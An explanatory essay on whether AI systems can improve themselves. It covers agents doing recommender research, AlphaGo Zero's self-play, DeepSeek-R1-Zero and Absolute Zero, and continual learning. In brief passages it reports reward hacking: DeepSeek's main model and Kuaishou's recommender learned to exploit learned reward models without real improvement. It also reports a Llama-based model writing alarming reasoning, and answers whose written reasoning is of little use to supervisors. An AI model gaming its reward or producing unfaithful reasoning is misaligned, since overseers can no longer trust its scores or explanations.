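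A newer version of the system ran for longer. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* that 560 of 636 experiments on recorded data beat the model Kuaishou was already using. Most of these experiments started from code that already beat that model, so it is more telling to compare each experiment with all the earlier ones it built on. In the longest-running setting, 7 of 77 refinements and 5 of 120 combinations of earlier results beat all their predecessors.

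Progress in that setting also slowed. Yang and colleagues tracked it for 16 days, using the same kind of ranking score as ByteDance's team. Kuaishou's existing model scored 77.37 per cent. The best new model had reached 79.72 per cent by day six, and the remaining days added 0.02 points. Retraining the same model can easily move its score by 0.2 points, so that gain may be noise. Part of the slowdown could be because the agents increasingly worked on simplifying the model and on its training objective. Still, a system that kept getting better at research should have improved the score more with a couple of hundred further attempts.

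### Where do the good ideas come from?

These companies all assessed their own systems on private data. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open test by a university team. The team reproduced six published recommenders and gave an agent twelve hours and one powerful graphics processor to improve each one. Three of the recommenders generate recommendations as OneRec does, and three predict clicks. The team tested three language models, paired in seven ways with software that lets them run code, and ran each pairing three times on each task. It calculated the final score using answers that the agents never saw.

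The agents beat the original recommender in 35 of 42 pairings of agent and task, and the average improvement across all 42 was 16.1 per cent. Gains averaged 29.2 per cent on the generative recommenders, a young design that nobody has tuned thoroughly, but only 3.1 per cent on the mature click predictors. On one task, which combined search and recommendation, the agents did worse than the original in five of the seven pairings.

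Tian and colleagues place research ability on a four-level scale: execution, engineering optimization, algorithmic innovation and conceptual innovation. They used a language model to sort 4,425 of the agents' experiments by kind. Engineering made up 91.7 per cent, mostly averaging the predictions of several models (59.0 per cent) and adjusting settings (26.2 per cent). The other 8.3 per cent changed what information a model used, how it was built or what it was trained to do. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents have mastered the lower two levels, show only marginal ability at algorithmic innovation and remain far from conceptual innovation.

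The percentages are shares of experiments, and the shares of the gains could be quite different. On one recommender, the best change to the settings and training schedule improved the score by 3.4 per cent, while adding item descriptions as input improved it by 6.6 per cent. Across all the tasks, more novel solutions tended to have larger gains (a correlation of 0.79). But an immature recommender leaves more room for both new ideas and large gains, so novelty may not be the cause.

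The team then tested whether a lack of ideas was limiting the agents, using one of the cheaper combinations. In the first condition, the agent worked as before. In the second, it had to think of eight ideas and pick the two or three most promising, which raised its scores by less than 1 per cent on average. In the third, it received a library of ideas from published research and winning entries in recommender competitions. Its average score was 14.23 per cent higher than in the first condition and 13.35 per cent higher than in the second. The gain ranged from 0.25 per cent on one click predictor to about 41 per cent on one generative recommender.

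The same agent could therefore carry out good ideas that it hadn't come up with. A stronger language model might have had better ideas of its own, but Tian and colleagues didn't repeat this part of the test with one. They had also cut the agents off from the internet, whereas the agents at Alibaba and Kuaishou routinely read new papers. Company agents can thus get round part of the problem by drawing on ideas that, for now, come mostly from human researchers, who contribute to the system's progress even if they have never heard of it.

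It is less clear how well agents choose between ideas. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded experiments from Kuaishou, using different methods to choose up to 20 of them. On the largest set, random choice led to slightly better models than two of the three agent-based methods. On a small set, an unconstrained agent needed about 11 picks to reach the best result, compared with 18 for random choice.

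### Faster engineering, so far

Companies elsewhere mostly describe their agents as help for engineers. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that plans and runs experiments on advertising models for weeks at a time, shutting down while a model trains and resuming when it finishes. Engineers approve its plan and computing budget, and they decide what to launch. Meta says three engineers prepared improvements for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model, or sixteen in all. It also says the agent "doubled average model accuracy", but the claim is hard to use because Meta doesn't explain how it measured accuracy or give the starting figure. A companion system, described in Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), writes the low-level code that makes such models run efficiently on different chips.

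*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an advertising system in which people check the work at the end of every stage. Its developers call it a "force multiplier" for engineers, especially on the many models that experts rarely have time for. *NOVA* (2026) describes an agent that changes the structure of recommender systems and rejects faulty changes before money is spent on training. One of its designs increased the value of sales in a live test.

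Yang and colleagues' definition of autonomy fits nearly all of these systems. Their agents carry on research without a new request for each experiment, but people set the goals and constraints, control what goes live, and must approve any change the agents propose to their own tools and instructions.

I would expect a break to look different from this, and so far the evidence points to faster engineering.

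Agents make many more changes than engineers do, and their changes are about as large or smaller. Companies have a strong incentive to make their own systems look good, so their reports of modest gains are fairly believable. But like the OneRec papers, these reports leave out the earlier rate of improvement.

Agents also can't speed up live tests on users. Kuaishou's newer system takes about 34 minutes to prepare a typical proposal, but Alibaba's live test took seven days, and an agent that thought ten times faster would still have had to wait the full seven days. It can run more tests at once, at least until they begin to interfere with one another. Offline screening also helps, but it is imprecise. In a separate study by Lao and colleagues, 104 new designs beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's model on public data. The team sent 22 of them to live tests and found two worth launching.

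A better video recommender also doesn't make Gemini better at writing code. The agents improve their notes and instructions, which helped by a few per cent at Alibaba, but a large gain in their ability would probably require a new language model. For YouTube or Kuaishou, such a gain depends mainly on progress in general-purpose AI.

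## What happens when human examples are removed from training?

Better recommenders depend largely on better general-purpose AI. Researchers in that field have taken people out of one part of the process by having systems learn from their own attempts instead of imitating human examples. In a few cases, they also trained a similar system on human examples, which comes close to the controlled comparison needed to test the claim about a turning point.

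### Go without human games

The idea is older than most of the systems in use today. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by self-play, meaning that it played against itself, and came close to the level of the best human players. (Later versions also used some features of the position that Tesauro had designed by hand.)

Go took another quarter of a century. In March 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. DeepMind had first trained it to predict human experts' moves, then had it improve by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It started with random moves and became stronger than all its predecessors.

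AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to look ahead. Before each move it runs 1,600 short simulations, and at every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

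Q is the average estimate of the positions the search has reached through this move. P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. U falls with each try, so the search turns to other moves unless Q stays high. After about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search more closely. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's 10 per cent toward 50 per cent. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives the move a higher probability from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further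 ahead. The search then finds still better moves, which the network learns in turn.

This loop could reinforce its own mistakes if nothing outside it supplied a correction. The correction comes from the end of the game, when the rules determine the winner. Training reduces the following quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of (π × log p) + c × (size of the parameters)²

Here z is the actual result (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network give each move. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, discourages large parameter values. The network therefore learns which moves to favour from the search and how to judge positions from actual wins and losses.

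The first version trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, though that program had trained for several months. After 72 hours it played that program under match conditions and won 100 games to 0. A second version, with a larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest program until then, 89 games to 11.

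A less famous test is better evidence about human examples. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as the self-taught player's to predict expert moves from an online Go server. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting both the moves and the results of professional games. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours, so predicting human moves more accurately no longer meant playing better.

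That test changes two things at once, though. The human games are a fixed collection, while self-play keeps producing new games at the program's current level. The self-taught player's advantage may have come from the endless supply of suitable opponents rather than the absence of human habits.

AlphaGo Master helps to separate the effect of removing human data from that of other improvements, because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-designed features. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Lee (the version that beat Lee Sedol) was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, 5,185. Master, which still used human data, was therefore 1,119 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, more than three-quarters of the total improvement. AlphaGo Zero, which did not use human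 data, was rated 327 points higher than Master. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points.

Removing human examples from Go therefore did no harm and probably helped, but it wasn't the main reason for the 100–0 result. Nor did strength leap upward at some point in training. Silver and colleagues describe smooth progress, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that each round of the loop improved the program by a small amount. Three hours in, it chased captures like a human beginner. It went on to find standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations they hadn't known. (Whether Go programs as a whole jumped above trend depends on how fast their ratings had been rising before.)

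The method also worked in games other than Go. *AlphaZero*, a more general version, started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess and shogi within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

### Mathematics without worked solutions

A language model can't start from random output in the same way. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a model that wrote at random would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. Experiments with language models therefore keep a lot of the human material.

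DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known of them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text. It had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and e-books in Chinese and English. Guo and colleagues then went straight to reinforcement learning, skipping the usual step of training the model on worked solutions that show it how to answer questions. They rewarded the model for getting the final answer right and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but did not restrict how it reasoned.

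For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Training then scored each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1 each while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

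During training, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" when the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its reasoning.

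Performance also jumped at step 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps because the engineers had just doubled the maximum length of an answer. Anyone who saw only the performance curve might mistake this jump for the moment when self-teaching took off.

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was unpleasant to read and mixed English and Chinese. It also did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek brought examples back for the model it planned to release. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote thousands more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the original base model on these examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on further examples.

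| Model | What it had just learned from | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checked answers only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, early | Rewritten examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, after first reinforcement learning | Checked answers | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, after further examples | Reasoning, writing and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
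| R1, released | Checked answers and predicted preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The instruction scores come from a test called IF-Eval, and the scores for open-ended requests from AlpacaEval 2.0.

The fairest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning. Both had learned from checked answers, but only R1 had been trained on the rewritten examples. The examples made it much better at following instructions and no better at mathematics. (R1 also had a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.) The table can't show how R1-Zero would compare with a model trained on human-written solutions with the same computing power, which is the comparison needed to test the claim.

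### Problems that the model sets itself

DeepSeek still needed people to supply the problems. Its reinforcement learning data included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, and tens of thousands more in science and logic. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own problems.

In their system, the model proposes a short computer program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Each puzzle leaves out one of these three parts, so the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or work out the program from examples of what it does. Python checks each answer.

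The same model both sets and solves the puzzles, so the danger is that it will set easy ones. Zhao and colleagues prevented this with a separate reward for setting them:

reward for a puzzle = 1 − share of attempts that succeed (or 0 if all of them fail or all succeed)

The model receives a reward of 0.125 for proposing a puzzle that it solves in seven of eight attempts, 0.875 for one that it solves only once, and nothing for an impossible one. The reward is highest for puzzles the model can barely solve, so as it improves, it has to propose harder ones to get the same reward.

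On average across mathematics and programming, the resulting model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. The lead was modest, but it showed that a model could perform as well without those problems. Larger starting models also gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

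"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The starting models had already learned from huge quantities of human text and code, and researchers chose the programming language, the kinds of puzzle and the rewards. One of the models, built on Meta's Llama, occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming. They had no otherwise identical model trained on human problems to compare it with, so this behaviour can't be attributed to self-teaching.

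### New ability, or ability that was already there?

Reinforcement learning without human examples could give a model abilities that the base model lacked, or it could make the model reliable at things the base model already got right occasionally. In the second case, the abilities would come from human text, and self-teaching would improve the model only until it could reliably use what it had learned from that text.

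Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p in one attempt will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help. Giving a model many attempts therefore shows roughly which problems it can solve at all.

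They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then tried it on mathematics problems that it hadn't met in training:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scored nearly three times as high as the base model, but with 256 attempts the base model solved more problems. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model eventually solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve.

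Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* by examining base models before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's base model for R1-Zero already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but that didn't reliably make its answers more accurate. Some of the growth in the length of its answers was probably an unintended effect of the training formula, which divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a long mistake is penalized less per word than a short one.

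One reply is that the many-attempts test counts lucky guesses as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning then helped at every number of attempts. This is a reasonable correction for mathematics, where the answer may be a small whole number. But lucky guesses don't explain the results in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues had also read the successful solutions to the hardest problems in one mathematics set. They found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

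Another reply is that the training was too short. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what models could solve.

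Their own experiments show why plain reinforcement learning tends to stall. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from questions beyond its present ability. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise reports that training fails when the problems are too hard for the base model to explore.

Cai and colleagues overcame this with a small number of worked solutions from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of its ability. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, trained it on the teacher's solutions to these twenty, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas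 it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

This is good evidence that the limit can move and that something from outside moved it. The numbers are less reliable than they look because two of the three tests were annual AIME competitions of 30 problems each, so each problem is worth more than three points. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters against 671 billion for DeepSeek's, so the results don't settle what the largest models can learn by themselves.

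On balance, plain reinforcement learning seems mostly to draw on ability that pretraining supplied, at least in runs as short as these. The gains can still matter a great deal in practice, because a model that is right three times in four is useful in ways that a model with a rare correct answer among hundreds of attempts is not. But these results give little support to the idea that removing human examples will let a language model keep improving as AlphaGo Zero did.

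### It takes a cheap and accurate checker

In every one of these successes, a machine could easily check whether an attempt had succeeded. The rules of Go determine who has won, a program can compare a number with the right answer, and Python can run code to check it. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that "can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", provided they also have hard questions and enough computing power.

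The researchers could not always meet this condition. They left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because proofs were hard to check, and they made little progress on large software problems because each check took so long. For writing and similar tasks, they trained a separate model to predict which of two answers was better, but the main model soon learned to score well without improving. They therefore used these predicted preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

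Building a checker may also take a lot of human work. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 problems from programming competitions whose official tests weren't public. It had a language model write candidate tests, then ran contestants' old submissions through them, discarding tests that correct programs failed and keeping those that caught faulty ones. The tests could then mark answers during training without human help, but building them had depended on the work of thousands of programmers who didn't know it would be used this way.

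Even a perfect check of the answer doesn't cover everything people might care about. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding right answers isn't enough to make the written reasoning checkable, or to ensure that the answer depends on it. A model can therefore give a right answer with an explanation that is of little use to anyone trying to supervise it.

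A recommender's reward comes from people, which causes several difficulties. DeepSeek's model could compare 16 answers to the same question, but a video site can't show one viewer 16 different screens at the same moment to see which she prefers. YouTube also refused to show its users random videos, whereas AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because playing Go badly harmed no one. Finally, a viewer's taste may change within a day, unlike the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

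Kuaishou has plenty of data, since its users react to more videos in a day than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. But those reactions show only what users did, and someone who watches a video to the end may still regret it. A model that predicts reactions would check recommendations much faster than users can, but a recommender can learn to exploit the model, as Kuaishou's did. So a recommender that needs no engineers is conceivable, but it couldn't become independent the way AlphaGo Zero did.

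### Do the gains carry over to open-ended tasks?

A recommender might not need its own checker if skill learned on checkable tasks carried over to recommending. Zhao and colleagues found some encouraging evidence of skill carrying over between tasks. Two of their 7-billion-parameter models practised only on code puzzles, yet improved at mathematics by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models that had learned from human-selected programming problems improved by only 0.65 points on average. But mathematics and programming are closely related, and a machine can check answers in both.

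DeepSeek's training stages are a better test of distant tasks. During R1's first reinforcement learning stage, its AIME score rose by 15 points. On two tests of open-ended requests, its AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points and its ArenaHard score fell by 3.8. Both of these scores rose much more later, when DeepSeek added writing examples and predicted preferences to the training.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debate what wider transfer would mean. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that AI systems will often have to learn practical work inside real organisations, where data arrives slowly and mistakes can be expensive. This would limit the speed of progress however good the systems become at games and code. He agrees that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would an agent that could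 reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and costly to sell. When they spoke, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents that reliable.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, worries that companies may develop much more flexible systems almost entirely through simulated tasks and internal use. Training could then improve a system a little in each round, as it did with AlphaGo Zero, but the system would still be far more flexible than anything people outside the company had used before.

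## What changes when a system keeps learning after release?

AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go over 40 days, but it had stopped learning by the time it beat AlphaGo Master. Engineers likewise train most AI systems and then freeze their parameters before release, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. A language model therefore answers its millionth user with the same parameters as its first, and improves only when engineers release a new version.

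Continual learning means updating a model's parameters after release, while it is in use. ByteDance's recommender does this every minute, but language models mostly don't.

Suppose a clerk tells a language model on Monday that her firm's invoices need a project code. The model can follow this instruction for the rest of the conversation because its input (called the context) includes everything she has said so far. On Tuesday she starts a new conversation, and the model leaves out the code. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) says this kind of improvement "is not retained once the feedback is removed". A model that learned continually would have adjusted its parameters on Monday and would add the code on Tuesday without a reminder.

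The clerk could also save the instruction in a file that the model reads every morning. Much of the disagreement about continual learning is over whether files like this, together with frequent retraining, can achieve the same results.

### New lessons can damage old ones

A network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so training it on invoices can make it worse at writing letters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens even in a model with a single parameter, w. Suppose the error on an old task is (w − 1)² and the error on a new one is (w − 3)². Earlier training has set w to 1, where the old task's error is 0. Training on the new task alone then moves w to 3, which raises the old task's error to 4. At w = 2 each error would be 1, for a total of 2 instead of 4, but training on the new task alone doesn't stop there.

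Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, state the usual aim as keeping the total error low over every task so far:

total error = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ

Lₖ is the error on the newest task. The difficulty is that the system has little or no access to data from the earlier tasks. A network with billions of parameters may well have settings that suit all the tasks, but ordinary training on new data does nothing to find them.

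One remedy, called replay, mixes some old examples into the new training. Another adds a penalty for moving parameters that mattered before. In the one-parameter model, training would then reduce

(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, w settles at 2. With λ = 9 it gets only as far as 1.2, which protects the old task almost completely but leaves the new one mostly unlearned. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of this type, gives each parameter its own penalty according to its importance for earlier tasks.

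Other methods reserve separate parameters for separate tasks. ByteDance's recommender already has some of this protection, because learning about one viewer doesn't change the parameters for other viewers. Language models' parameters aren't divided in this way.

The evidence on how badly language models forget is mixed. Luo and colleagues, whose work is covered in Hou and colleagues' survey, kept training models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on new instructions. Knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all got worse, and the larger models declined more. But Zheng and colleagues found that some apparent forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge and has only stopped applying it to the task. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on large new bodies of text with almost no forgetting, by raising the learning rate again and mixing in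 a little of the old text.

### Losing the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues studied what they call loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new tasks. This is a different problem from forgetting, which makes a network do badly on old tasks.

Researchers trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats from houses, then trained the same networks on thousands more pairs, one after another. The pairs didn't get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Networks scored up to 88 per cent on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair they did about as well as a linear network, a far simpler kind that can't build complex features in layers, and some did worse.

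A simulated ant showed the same problem even though its surroundings did not change. It learned to walk by reinforcement learning and improved for about 3 million steps. Then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units, the small elements that do its calculations, had become inactive.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a small fraction of the least-used units new random parameters at each step. This maintained the networks' ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. Penalizing large parameters also helped in many cases.

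Those were small networks, and Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic test on large language models would cost too much. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) has since found the problem in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting the parameters that represent individual words). It appeared earlier in the smaller models. Far larger models such as DeepSeek's could take much longer to develop the problem, or might never develop it in practice.

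Newer methods for reducing forgetting use models' existing ability to learn from examples in a prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give a worked example to one copy of a model, called the teacher. Another copy, the student, answers without the example, and training moves it toward what the teacher would have written. Training the student on its own output instead of someone else's text seems to disturb its other abilities less. In the paper's tests, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

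*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage on programming problems, with less damage to other abilities than the method DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. If these results hold in larger models and over longer periods, what a model learns temporarily from its context could become a lasting change in its parameters. But learning a few skills in sequence still falls far short of years of uninterrupted work.

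### The argument that this is the missing step

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, of the AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI is at "a pivotal moment". They think that human text is running out as a source of progress, and that an AI system that only imitates people can't get far beyond them. They expect agents in the coming era to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

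In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect four changes. Agents will learn from a continuous stream of experience that lasts for years, instead of from separate short conversations. They will act in the world directly, for example by running code or operating laboratory equipment. Their rewards will come from the measured consequences of their actions instead of an expert's opinion. They will plan by predicting what their actions will do, perhaps in ways quite unlike human reasoning.

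For example, a health assistant could track someone's sleep, activity and diet for months. Its reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and how satisfied the user reports being would change how much each measure counts. People would still influence the objective, although Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning without people.

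Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. A formal proving system checked its work, giving it the kind of quick, accurate feedback that made self-teaching work in Go. AlphaProof's success is therefore weak evidence about the health assistant, which would have to wait months to learn whether its advice had helped.

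Silver and Sutton are also less definite about timing than their title suggests. They call the transition "imminent" but add that it may already have started, and TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reads them as dating the new era from AlphaProof in 2024. A footnote makes the boundary less clear by counting adaptation "by any means", including in context, as learning from experience, a definition that already covers the model that followed the clerk's instruction on Monday.

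Sutton has since taken a stricter line. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Sutton thinks language models can't learn on the job however large they become, so a new architecture will be needed and will make the present approach obsolete. His reason is what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much larger than any mind that nobody can teach a system everything in advance. The system has to learn about the particular people and problems it meets, and in a continual learner that knowledge "just goes into the weights" (the model's parameters).

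Patel agreed that learning on the job matters, since new employees become useful by learning a great deal about their clients' preferences and how the company works. But he saw no reason a language model couldn't be the starting point for such learning, because pretraining lets it get some answers right and experience can then improve it. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle rules out starting from human knowledge, but said that in practice researchers get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better. AlphaGo Master is a difficult case for his view, because it used human games and still accounted for most of the improvement over the version that beat Lee Sedol.

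In a June 2025 essay, Patel also expected continual learning to cause a huge discontinuity in the value of AI models, because one model could pool what its copies had learned in thousands of different jobs. By December he expected a more gradual change. He compared continual learning to learning from context, which already worked in 2020 and which researchers have been improving since.

Pooling what the copies learn could produce a jump, but it may be harder than it sounds. Sutton told Patel that a copy might change so much that the original could no longer absorb what it had learned, and that outside information could take over or corrupt the system receiving it. He called this a way to "lose your mind". If each copy has to learn separately, continual learning would still be very useful, but each workplace would benefit only as its own copy learned.

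### Oak Lab's plan

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed described their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. When an interviewer suggested that assistants already learn through memories and context, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." In his view, training creates the concepts a model thinks with, and this shouldn't happen only once.

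Sutton also said that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His proposed cure has two parts. In the first, each parameter gets its own step size (the amount by which a new example can change it), which the system learns as it goes. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would alter only a few parameters. The second part is continual backpropagation, which keeps supplying new random units.

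Javed doesn't think these methods can be added to an existing language model. A new model would have to learn from scratch, acquiring knowledge and a way of learning at the same time. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and he thinks this is why the big laboratories, which have products to sell, won't try this approach.

If Sutton is right, progress on the new approach could go almost unnoticed until it overtook the old one, and users might then experience a sudden change. But Oak Lab so far has only a plan, and Sutton said he hoped to have the learning method working in the next couple of years. He said this to a venture capital firm with which he had been discussing investment.

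### Notes and frequent retraining

The alternative is to leave the released model unchanged and change what surrounds it. Hou and colleagues count stored memories, skill libraries and parameter changes as forms of continual learning. They describe each method by when learning happens, where the system stores the result and what drives the change. One method can fit several descriptions, and a lesson can later move from a file of notes into the parameters.

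A major advantage of notes is that they can't overwrite the model. *DYNA* (2026) stores new facts in an outside database, so the model itself never changes. Notes can also improve performance, as Alibaba's recommender agents did worse without their memory of past rounds.

A note can record that invoices need a project code, but it is much less clear that notes could teach a model a skill that people learn through years of practice and can hardly put into words. The system also has to find the right note when it needs it, and the context has limited room. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context but insists that the parameters must also be able to change.

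Developers can change released systems by retraining them, and some now do so often. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which users' machines collect records of what a model did, a central server extracts lessons and trains the model on them, and the improved model goes back to the users.

The company Cursor runs a loop of this type in a commercial product. Its code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

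0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 per cent. The programmers' choices supply the feedback, but Cursor's engineers decided how annoying a bad suggestion is. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, but its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher, so programmers accepted about the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which helps people concentrate but isn't a new ability to write code.

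Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in March 2026 that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must pass a set of tests before release. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. They don't say how many updates this took, so we can't calculate a rate of progress. The gains look much like those of the recommender companies.

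Javed accepts that Cursor's models learn continually, but calls the method inefficient. It combines data from many thousands of users into one update, so an individual who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. Combining the data also makes the method safe, because an update based on one person's data would damage what the model already knew.

| Arrangement | What changes | How soon | Who gets the change |
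|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a conversation | The context | At once | One user, until the conversation ends |
| Stored notes | A file the model reads | By the next conversation | Whoever shares the file |
| Composer's retraining | The model's parameters | About five hours | All its users |
| ByteDance's online training | Mostly numbers for particular users and items | About a minute | Mainly the users and items concerned |
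| Oak Lab's aim | The parameters of one copy | At once | The copy's own user |

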